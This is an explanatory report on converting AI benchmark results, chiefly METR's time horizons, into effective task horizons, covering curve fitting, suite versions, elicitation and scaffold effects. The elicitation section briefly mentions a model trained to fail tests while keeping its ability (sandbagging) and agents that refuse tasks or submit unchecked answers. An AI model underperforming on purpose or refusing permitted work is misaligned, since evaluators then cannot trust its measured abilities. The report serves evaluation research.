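# Converting AI benchmark results into effective task horizons: elicitation, reliability and task complexity

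## What a task horizon measures and why it has to be adjusted

A task horizon, or time horizon, expresses an AI system's ability as a task length. Evaluators time skilled people on a set of tasks, run the AI system on the same tasks, and work out the task length at which the system succeeds at a chosen rate. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It does better on shorter tasks, so its 80% horizon is less than two hours.

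The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, that tests leading AI models. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR split off from another AI safety group in 2023, relies mainly on private philanthropy, and accepts free computing credits but no money from the major AI companies. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method to provide a scale that would outlast any single benchmark. Co-author David Rein explained on the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that the tasks in one benchmark tend to be about equally hard, so models go from failing most of them to passing most of them, and then the score stops moving. The time that tasks take humans covers a much wider range. On that scale, GPT-2, from 2019,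 scores two seconds and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, scores 110 minutes.

### The case of GPT-5

METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. The LessWrong user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Both figures describe the same model on the same tasks. Someone who can tolerate half of attempts failing would use the 50% horizon, but someone who needs four successes in five would use the 80% horizon, which is less than a fifth as long.

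A model with a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks can succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current measurements, breaks down GPT-5's results on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 solved about a third of them on every run, failed about a third on every run, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the 50% figure therefore reflects which task the model gets, and retrying would help mainly with the mixed third.

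The estimate is also imprecise. METR's 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 ran from 68 to 281 minutes, about a factor of two on either side of the point estimate.

### The tasks and the people who timed them

The original suite had 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven hard problems in machine learning research, all rated at eight hours. The other 66 were SWAA (software atomic actions) tasks, single steps of one to 30 seconds that METR wrote to measure models from before 2023 as well.

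A three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for a graphics processor, with the goal of making the tool 30 times faster. A program scores every task, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure.

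Nearly all of this is software work. Rein gave AXRP several reasons: METR worries most about AI systems that are good at software, cybersecurity and AI research; developers concentrate on the same areas; and a program can check the answers. He agreed that a horizon measured on software tasks overstates what models can do in fields that developers have neglected.

Kwa and colleagues measured human times from more than 800 attempts, called human baselines, totalling 2,529 hours. The participants were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asked them to work as fast as they could. For most tasks, the official length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. Researchers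 estimated the length of the 21 HCAST tasks that had no baseline.

Some of these choices affect the horizon estimate. On HCAST and RE-Bench, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and METR left the failures out of its time estimates. METR (2026) explained that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. Counting a failed six-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than six hours would have raised the time estimates, and therefore the horizons. Using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would have added about 25%.

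A bigger issue is whose time a task horizon measures. The people METR timed had no prior context on the tasks, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. When Kwa and colleagues tested a small set of real tasks from METR's own codebase, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Two hours of contractor time would therefore be about 7 to 24 minutes for those staff. Anyone applying a horizon to work inside an established team has to know whether it is based on outsiders' or insiders' time.

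### Version 1.0 and version 1.1

In January 2026, METR replaced its March 2025 task suite, now called version 1.0, with version 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total to 228 tasks. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its testing from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. It then remeasured 14 models.

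| Model | 50% horizon, version 1.0 (minutes) | 50% horizon, version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (the "1106" version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon grew by more than half between the two measurements, although the model itself did not improve. The increase came mainly from changes to the tasks, with some random variation between runs and a small contribution from the new testing software. The new values mostly fall inside the old confidence intervals, so they don't contradict version 1.0, but a horizon quoted without its version is ambiguous by tens of percent. The doubling time for models since 2023 also fell from 165 days to 131, because the horizons of older models shifted down and those of newer models shifted up.

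Measurements remain weakest for long tasks. METR had human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. As models improved, few tasks were left that they could not do, and measurements of the longest horizons became unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March 2026 METR (2026) described correcting a mistake in its curve fitting, which cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of early models by less. By May METR was warning on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the 1.1 suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated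 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. The same article puts the doubling time on the earlier plot at four months, close to the 131 days of version 1.1.

### Two misreadings

A two-hour task horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, with human time serving as a measure of difficulty. People often misread it as how long the AI can work alone. METR finds that AI agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do, partly because they often write code in one go and look fewer things up. Conversely, if a company leaves an agent running for 30 hours, that doesn't show a 30-hour horizon, because a person might have done the same work in an afternoon.

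The other misreading is to add up the lengths of separate tasks. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one within the hour. A long task in the relevant sense is hard to split this way. METR's example is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. The horizon a project requires therefore depends on the longest piece that people can't usefully divide, and the project's total length is a poor guide to it.

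### Three reasons to adjust the number

A measured horizon applies to one setup, one success rate and one collection of tasks, but the person using it usually cares about different ones.

Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, through prompts, tools, more computing power, repeated attempts or extra training. Much of this work goes into the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs its loop of actions. METR does a moderate amount of elicitation. It tries out scaffolds on a small development set, fixes failures unrelated to ability, and then runs the model six times per task on a separate test set. A company that spends months fitting a model to its own work may get more out of it, so adjusting for elicitation usually lengthens the horizon. The size of the adjustment varies by model. When METR ran the old tasks under both Vivaria and Inspect, o3's horizon was 94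 minutes under Vivaria and 78 under Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 under Vivaria and 164 under Inspect. Much of that difference is noise, though the drop in o3's task scores was statistically significant.

By contrast, requiring a success rate above 50% shortens the horizon. On version 1.0, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Its 50% horizon was more than double GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer, so the size of the improvement depends on the success rate required. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because METR fits both figures from a single simple curve, and better results on very long tasks can lower the 80% estimate.

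Horizons also need adjusting for task complexity. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can check the answers. Real work is often vague, intertwined with other people's work and hard to grade, so a model that handles a four-hour test task may fail at a four-hour job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, on their own, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If these figures are treated as points on a success curve, 50% success falls at around two or three hours, far below the estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks earlier that year. The two measurements use different tasks, and OpenAI estimated the human times, so dividing one by the other would give a spurious correction factor, but it is hard to dispute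 that the horizon is shorter on real work. Success also varied with the kind of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the systems that run finished models.

The effective horizon is the measured horizon after all of these adjustments. It is the length of real task, measured by the time a skilled human would need, that the system would complete at the success rate the use requires when set up as its users would set it up.

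### The steps of the conversion

1. Fit the success curve. At what human task length does this system succeed half the time on the test tasks?
2. Allow for elicitation. How much longer would that length be if the people running the system had prepared it as well as its real users will?
3. Move to the required success rate. How much shorter must a task be before the system succeeds as often as the use demands?
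4. Adjust for task complexity. How much harder for the system is a real task than a test task that takes a person equally long?
5. Compare the result with the required horizon. Does the effective horizon reach the length at which a timeline model, a forecast of when AI will pass some milestone such as automating coding, counts the milestone as met?

In its simplest form the arithmetic of steps 2 to 4 is

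effective horizon = measured 50% horizon × E ÷ (R × C)

where E is the elicitation boost, R is the ratio of the 50% horizon to the horizon at the required rate, and C is the factor by which real work shortens the horizon. Because the factors multiply, so do their errors. If each of the three is uncertain by a factor of two, the result could be off by a factor of eight when all of them err in the same direction.

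Multiplying also assumes that a given factor means the same thing everywhere on the scale, and there is evidence that it does not. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about two and 30 minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. An adjustment estimated on ten-minute tasks may be badly wrong for ten-hour ones.

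Step 5 works only if the two horizons it compares use the same success rate and count the same kind of worker's time. If a forecaster states the required horizon at 80% success, in the time of engineers who know the code base, it cannot be compared with a horizon at 50% success in contractor time, even though both are in hours.

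## Fitting the success curve and reading off the 50 percent horizon

A benchmark run produces a list of successes and failures on tasks of known length. To turn the list into a horizon, METR fits a success curve, which gives the AI system's chance of success at each task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

### The logistic model

METR uses a logistic curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

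Here t is the time the task takes a skilled person, and p is the probability that the system completes it. The fit estimates h and β. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β is the slope, and the larger it is, the faster p falls as tasks get longer.

Because the formula uses logarithms, only ratios of task length matter. Going from one hour to two hurts the odds of success exactly as much as going from ten hours to twenty. At a typical slope, each doubling of length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. For a system with a two-hour horizon, that gives these predictions:

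| Task length | Predicted success |
| --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

Success rates decline gradually as tasks get longer. A system with a two-hour horizon should still complete about one in seven 16-hour tasks and fail about one in seven 15-minute tasks.

### Other success rates, and a slope with two units

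Solving the logistic formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at success rate p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80% success, 1/p − 1 is one quarter, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β).

This version of the formula needs β in natural-log units, meaning the change in log-odds each time the task gets 2.72 times longer. Some sources quote the slope per doubling of task length instead. A slope of 0.6 per doubling is the same as 0.6 ÷ 0.693, or about 0.87, per natural-log unit (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2). Both lead to the same place:

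- In natural-log units, 4^(1/0.87) is about 4.9.
- In doublings, the log-odds have to rise by ln 4, or 1.39, to get from 50% to 80%. At 0.6 per doubling that takes 2.31 halvings of the task length, and 2^2.31 is about 5.0.

The 80% horizon is therefore about a fifth of the 50% horizon. It is easy to put 0.6 straight into the natural-log formula by mistake, which gives a tenth. For a two-hour 50% horizon, this error gives an 80% horizon of 12 minutes instead of 24.

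A model's published 50% and 80% horizons are enough to calculate the slope, which helps when a source doesn't state the slope's units. In natural-log units, the slope β is ln 4 divided by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon. GPT-5's original horizons of 137 and 25 minutes give a β of 0.81, or 0.56 per doubling of task length.

### Estimating the curve and its error bars

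METR picks the h and β that make the observed results most probable. If S is the share of attempts that succeeded on a task and p is the curve's prediction, the fit maximises the sum, over all tasks, of

w × (S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p))

This way of scoring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A failure adds 0.7 to the loss where the curve predicted 50% success and 6.9 where it predicted 99.9%, so a few odd failures on trivial tasks can reshape the whole curve.

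The weight w reduces the influence of near-duplicate tasks. The tasks fall into about 80 families of one to 20 similar tasks, and METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. METR fits each AI system separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the horizons of older ones.

The error bars come from a bootstrap, which resamples the data at random many times. Each round samples task families, then tasks within them, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve. The spread of the resulting horizons gives the confidence interval, which shows how much the estimate might have changed if METR had built a different set of tasks of the same kind. The interval doesn't account for errors in the human times or in the assumption that the curve is logistic.

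Sampling whole families matters because eight attempts at one task provide much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be all successes or all failures, but Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were.

Comparisons between models are slightly more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because all the models are tested on the same tasks. Even so, METR advised in January 2026 against caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

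Fitting a curve also lets tasks much longer or shorter than the horizon influence the estimate. The LessWrong user shash42 gave an example in *How to game the METR plot* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because zeros on tasks of two to four hours pulled the curve down. There were only six of these longer tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests. Version 1.0 of the suite had just 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that contained the best models' horizons during 2025, so solving one or two more could move a horizon noticeably.

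shash42 suspected that the logistic assumption also produced the exponential growth in horizons almost automatically. Replies to the post make that unlikely. A METR researcher swapped in a crude straight-line fit and still got exponential growth, and another commenter got a similar trend from local regression, which uses only tasks near the length in question. The local method gave wider intervals, since it cannot borrow strength from distant tasks. The trend seems to survive a change of curve much better than any single model's horizon does.

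### When only an overall score exists

Many benchmarks publish one percentage per model. One number cannot determine both h and β, so METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) assumes the slope. It sets β to 0.6 per doubling, the average on METR's own tasks, and looks for the h that satisfies

overall score = average over all tasks of σ(0.6 × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

The right-hand side rises steadily with h, so trial and error finds the answer quickly. For multiple-choice tests with a chance c of guessing correctly, c + (1 − c)σ(…) replaces σ(…).

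Suppose a benchmark has 40 tasks of 15 minutes, 40 of one hour and 20 of four hours, and a model scores 60%. A one-hour horizon would predict a score of 55%, and a two-hour horizon would predict 67%. The horizon that matches the 60% score is about 78 minutes. If the true slope were twice as steep as assumed, the horizon would be 64 minutes, so the error would be tolerable.

Suppose instead that the model scores 90%. The same calculation gives about 14 hours with the assumed slope and a little over five hours with the steeper one. The estimate depends mostly on the assumed slope because the horizon is longer than any of the tasks. METR had this problem with LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming problems whose true slope is much steeper than 0.6. The shortcut converted o4-mini's high scores into much longer horizons, when the true horizons were only somewhat longer. On METR's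 own suite, the shortcut's estimates were within a factor of two of the full method's, and usually within 25%.

A model's horizon can be estimated from its average score because the suite's task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. The range from one second to 30 hours spans about 17 doublings, so each doubling of the horizon should add around six percentage points to the average score. One commenter on *How to game the METR plot* noted that GPT-5 scored 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75%, although their horizons differ by a factor of two. A scoring bug that shifted the average by a few points would therefore change the estimated horizon substantially.

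It is worth checking where an unfamiliar benchmark's human times come from before using the shortcut. The times for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, are estimates for an engineer who already knows the code, so the resulting horizon is in terms of how long such an engineer would take. For OSWorld, a test of operating a computer through its screen, METR divided the recorded times by the human success rate of 72%, which raised every task's time by 38%. METR does not make that correction on its own suite.

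The second check is whether human time predicts difficulty for AI. METR drops a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half the models have a slope below 0.25 per doubling, and some video-understanding benchmarks fail this test. Even on METR's software tasks, human time predicts success less well than the smooth curve suggests. In the discussion of shash42's post, a commenter removed the very short tasks from version 1.0 and found that human time explained 51% of the variation in average success, down from 83%. Some of that drop comes from the narrower range of task lengths, which would lower the figure even if the underlying relation were the same.

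### From a capabilities index to a horizon

Another shortcut starts from many benchmarks at once. The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's benchmark scores into a single number, on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points roughly matched one doubling of METR's horizon. As a formula:

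new horizon = known horizon × 2^(difference in index points ÷ 5)

The rule works well for two models with similar scores. Epoch AI puts o3 at 147.1, 2.9 points below GPT-5, so GPT-5's horizon should be 1.5 times as long as o3's. The measured ratio was 1.5 on version 1.0 of METR's suite and 1.8 on version 1.1.

The rate of five index points per doubling fits the trend less well. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained 14 index points a year since September 2024, which at that rate implies a doubling time of 130 days. For models since 2024, METR (2026) measured doubling times of 109 days on version 1.0 and 89 days on version 1.1, which imply 4.2 and 3.4 points per doubling. The discrepancy grows with the size of the gain. A 15-point gain multiplies the horizon by 8 at five points per doubling and by 21 at 3.4.

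The index is also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for o3 runs from 145.3 to 148.5, which under the rule corresponds to a factor of about 1.6 in the horizon. Tuning a model to popular benchmarks inflates its scores, and a model specialised in one area, such as software, can score low on the index while being very good in that area.

People also apply the rule to different horizons. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives five points per doubling for the 80% horizon. The same figure holds for the 50% horizon only if all the models' success curves have the same slope. Naam also describes an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd used Anthropic's internal capability index, which adds a further conversion, and his estimate exceeds the longest task in version 1.1. Naam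 objects that such figures far exceed what models manage on real research work.

A regression is better than a fixed rule because it at least shows how well the relation fits. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) related METR's horizons to combined benchmark scores. For 14 models released since reasoning models appeared, the scores explained 98% of the variation. Both quantities rise with release date, so a close fit is partly to be expected. The regression predicted 16 hours for Claude Mythos before METR had tested it. METR's result was above 16 hours, a range where it gives no precise figure, so the prediction was about right as far as anyone can tell.

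### How much the analysis changes the answer

In March 2026 Alexander Barry of METR examined how much the published horizons depended on choices in the analysis. Much of the study concerns Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% horizon, at 11 hours 59 minutes. That horizon was near the upper end of the suite's range of task lengths, where the data constrain the curve least.

Barry began with the mistake that METR had just corrected. The old fitting procedure used a common technique called regularization, subtracting a penalty that grew with the square of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. A flatter curve crosses 80% earlier, so 80% horizons came out too short for all models. The 50% horizons came out too long for strong models, which succeed on most of the tasks, and tended to be too short for weak models.

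The logistic curve itself has a similar flattening effect. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models sometimes fail those, which makes the fitted slope shallower. Barry demonstrated this by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

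Barry then tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the data. Some allowed for a small failure rate on every task, some used curves with thicker tails, and some assumed no particular shape. For Opus 4.6, the estimated horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and two at 80%. To compare the methods, Barry hid one task family at a time and tested how well each method predicted it. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models did best, which suggests that much of the apparent difference in slope between models is noise.

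Removing the public tasks had little effect on most models' 50% horizons, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five remaining RE-Bench problems, which accounted for nearly all of the drop. Opus 4.6 always solved one that Opus 4.5 never had, and did much better than Opus 4.5 on three others. This looks like contamination, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Opus 4.6 was also strong on other optimisation problems. Barry concluded that a few tasks can change a horizon substantially.

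The study's greatest uncertainty was about errors in the human times. Barry estimated that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. With data this noisy, the tasks recorded as longest are disproportionately those whose lengths were overestimated, so a strong model gets too much credit for solving them. Some tasks recorded as short are actually long, and models' failures on them lower the 80% horizon.

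To estimate the size of the effect, Barry added more noise to the task lengths, tracked how the horizons changed, and extended the trend back to zero noise. This cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised its 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. Such extrapolation is risky, and Barry could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons | Effect on 80% horizons |
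| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing the mistaken penalty | Down by up to 20% | Generally up |
| Using another reasonable curve | Down by up to 35% | Up by as much as 100% |
| Using private tasks only | Mostly within 5–10%; Opus 4.6 down 40% | Mostly down |
| Correcting for noise in task lengths | Down about 30% (range 0–60%) | Up about 20% (range 0–50%) |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | Down 10–15% | Little change |

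Most of these changes shorten the 50% horizon and lengthen the 80% horizon, so the standard fit probably overstates the gap between them. For Opus 4.6, the standard fit puts the 50% horizon at about ten times the 80% horizon. The noise correction lowers that ratio to six, and adding a shared slope lowers it to about five, the ratio implied by the typical slope of 0.6 per doubling.

The lowest estimates, which apply the noise correction and use only private tasks, put Opus 4.6 at between five and six hours. That is less than half the headline figure but close to the 5.3-hour lower bound of METR's published interval. Barry considered the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these analytical decisions.

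### Equal multiples are not equal gains

All of these estimates treat human time as a measure of difficulty, and most assume that each doubling of it makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption in their re-analysis. They started from the shared-slope curve that had done best in Barry's comparison and replaced the logarithm of task length with a flexible function f:

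log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here α is the ability of one AI system, while β and f are the same for all systems. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated it as a spline, a smooth curve that can bend to fit the data. Their only constraint was that difficulty never falls as tasks get longer.

The fitted f rises in a nearly straight line except between two and 30 minutes, where it is flat. The 50% horizon is the task length at which βf equals α, so a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon much more where f is flat than where it is steep. So a system with a 15-minute horizon looks almost four times as good as one with a four-minute horizon, even though their success rates differ only modestly at every task length.

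The flexible curve predicted unseen task families better than the straight line on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian used. The improvement came largely from GPT-4-era systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The flexible curve moved some of these horizons outside METR's 95% intervals. For most individual systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The two fits nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so using the flexible curve barely changes a current model's 50% horizon.

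The shape of f matters when carrying a gain from short tasks to long ones. If a better scaffold lengthens a five-minute horizon, expressing the gain as a change in α and using f to convert it back into hours is safer than applying the same multiple to a five-hour horizon. This only works within the range of the data. Nobody knows whether f is steep or flat beyond 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect it to stay straight.

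Once rescaled, their ability scores also matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's numbers may be better understood as a general ability score expressed in hours. If so, they are still a good way to rank models even where the hours are inaccurate.

### Why estimates above 16 hours were unreliable

Estimating where a success curve crosses 50% requires tasks both shorter and longer than that point. Version 1.1 had few tasks on the longer side for the strongest models. The Decoder reported that only five of the version's 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30 hours. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, horizons of 20 and 60 hours fit its results almost equally well.

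When the bootstrap resamples about 80 task families, each family is missing from around 37% of the draws. If a draw leaves out the families containing the few long tasks that the model failed, almost nothing remains to pull the curve down, and the horizon estimate rises sharply. The lower end of the interval is more stable because there are plenty of medium-length tasks. This is why Opus 4.6's interval extends much further above the estimate than below it.

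Adding long tasks reduces the uncertainty at the upper end. METR reported that after version 1.1 more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. Claude Mythos Preview then became the first model with an estimate above 16 hours, and METR declined to give precise estimates in that range. According to The Decoder, METR thought the suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best ones then publicly known. A conversion should treat such a result as "at least 16 hours".

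Long tasks take many hours of expert work to time. Two attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than all the human attempts behind the original suite combined. The human times for the much longer tasks that METR added in November 2026 are estimates, according to Newsroom America. These tasks extend the range of the measurement, but if the estimates are as rough as the earlier ones, many will be off by a factor of two or more.

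## How much prompts, scaffolds and computing budgets change the result

A benchmark score measures a model together with its scaffold, which many researchers call a harness. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold. The same model solved 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use it.

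A model that completes a task without cheating can do that task, but a failure may be due to a missing tool, a confusing prompt or a budget that ran out, rather than to the model. Nobody can try every setup, so evaluators call their figures lower bounds. Kwa and colleagues spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of their models and less on the others, and they treat their horizons as reasonable lower bounds, as Starace (2026) notes in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. The bound allows only for imperfect elicitation, so memorised answers, cheating or inflated human times can still make the horizon too long.

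### METR's development-set procedure

In 2024 METR published example guidelines for elicitation, meant to help evaluators estimate what a model could do after moderate further improvement without doing all of that work themselves. METR gave three reasons why testing the model as supplied is not enough: someone might steal the model and retrain it, users of a widely released model will try many prompts and tools, and a developer could have trained the model to fail the test while keeping the underlying ability.

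The evaluator starts with the basics. These include training the model to follow instructions and use tools, giving it a command line and room to reason in writing, and providing some way to handle tasks too long for its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The evaluator then runs the agent on a development set, a group of tasks kept apart from the test, and sorts the failures:

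- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. A bug may cut off the instructions, or the agent may refuse the task or submit an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left.
- Real failures have no obvious fix. The model may reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept, or fail to use information from earlier in the task.
- Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. An agent that checks every step carefully may run out of budget, but one told to hurry will make more mistakes elsewhere.

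The boundary between spurious and real failures matters most because it determines which failures the evaluator may repair. METR asks whether an attentive non-expert could spot and correct the behaviour, and whether it keeps recurring in the same direction. For example, always assuming that tasks are easier than they are is a spurious failure, whereas misjudging the token budget in both directions is a real one.

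The evaluator keeps improving the setup until no spurious failures remain on the development set. The evaluator should also address the major real failures and tradeoffs, but may stop after tackling the five biggest causes if new ones keep appearing. Then the evaluator freezes the setup and runs the test set. Real failures on the test set count as failures. For spurious ones, the evaluator may fix the problem and rerun the task, patch it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the scaffold fits the development tasks too closely.

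Counting a spurious failure as a success can overstate an agent's ability, because an agent helped past one obstacle might have failed at the next. METR described the guidelines as informed guesses, and had not yet run a full evaluation this way or checked that the types of failure behave as described. The guidelines include a test of whether the elicitation was good enough, in which the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and another team tries to do so.

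METR still uses separate development and test sets, but it now relies mostly on two general scaffolds. In ReAct, the agent takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives strategic advice, several propose actions, and several more rate the proposals before the scaffold carries out the best one. METR has not optimised either scaffold for a particular developer's models. In preliminary measurements, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe.

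### Claude Code and Codex against METR's scaffolds

Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more work into their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, than METR has put into its scaffolds. The April 2026 post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argued that METR's chart had therefore underestimated the best systems since May 2025. The post was corrected after a commenter pointed out that METR had tested both products and found no significant difference from its own scaffolds.

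A METR researcher measured the time horizons of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex on the version 1.1 tasks, and compared them with the existing horizons from ReAct and Triframe. METR reported the results in February 2026. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, so neither had a clear advantage. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe looked better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

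The researcher also checked whether the comparison was unfair to the commercial products. Where these products had done much worse than METR's scaffolds, the researcher read the transcripts, found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers for containing spaces or line breaks, and rescored them. The budget of 8 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) might also have been too small for Opus 4.5, because its score in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by that point. A new run with 32 million tokens barely changed the horizon.

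Judging by the transcripts, the products may have gained so little because their developers built them for programmers who check in often, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 found at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it instead of starting again.

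This is good evidence against a large hidden gain for these two models, but it does not show that the scaffolds are equally good. METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, a variant that might make better use of the Codex scaffold. The researcher doubted that it would more than double the horizon, but a doubling would still equal about four months of progress at the rate METR measured on the same tasks.

### Scaffold comparisons on public benchmarks

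Vats and Golev (2026), in the ICML workshop paper *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that scaffolds with similar success rates had very different costs. They ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, with a 15-minute limit per attempt. Qwen solved 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. MiniMax solved 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two.

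OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. The agents took similar numbers of turns, so the difference came from the amount of text in each turn, and perhaps partly from how the scaffolds count tokens. When Goose failed, it had mostly stopped after faulty reasoning, while OpenHands-SDK more often submitted a wrong solution or ran out of turns. With MiniMax, OpenCode ran out of time on ten of the 50 tasks, and a longer limit might have let it solve some of them.

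Vats and Golev ran each combination only once. Their 95% interval for the eight-point gap extends from zero to 18 points, so the study can't rule out a substantial effect. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) addressed the problem of single runs by also rerunning the same model in the same scaffold. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line.

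On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, rerunning the same setup typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%. Much of the apparent scaffold effect in a single run is therefore luck. On a larger set of 445 tasks, eight of the 12 differences between scaffolds were small enough to rule out a true gap of more than five points.

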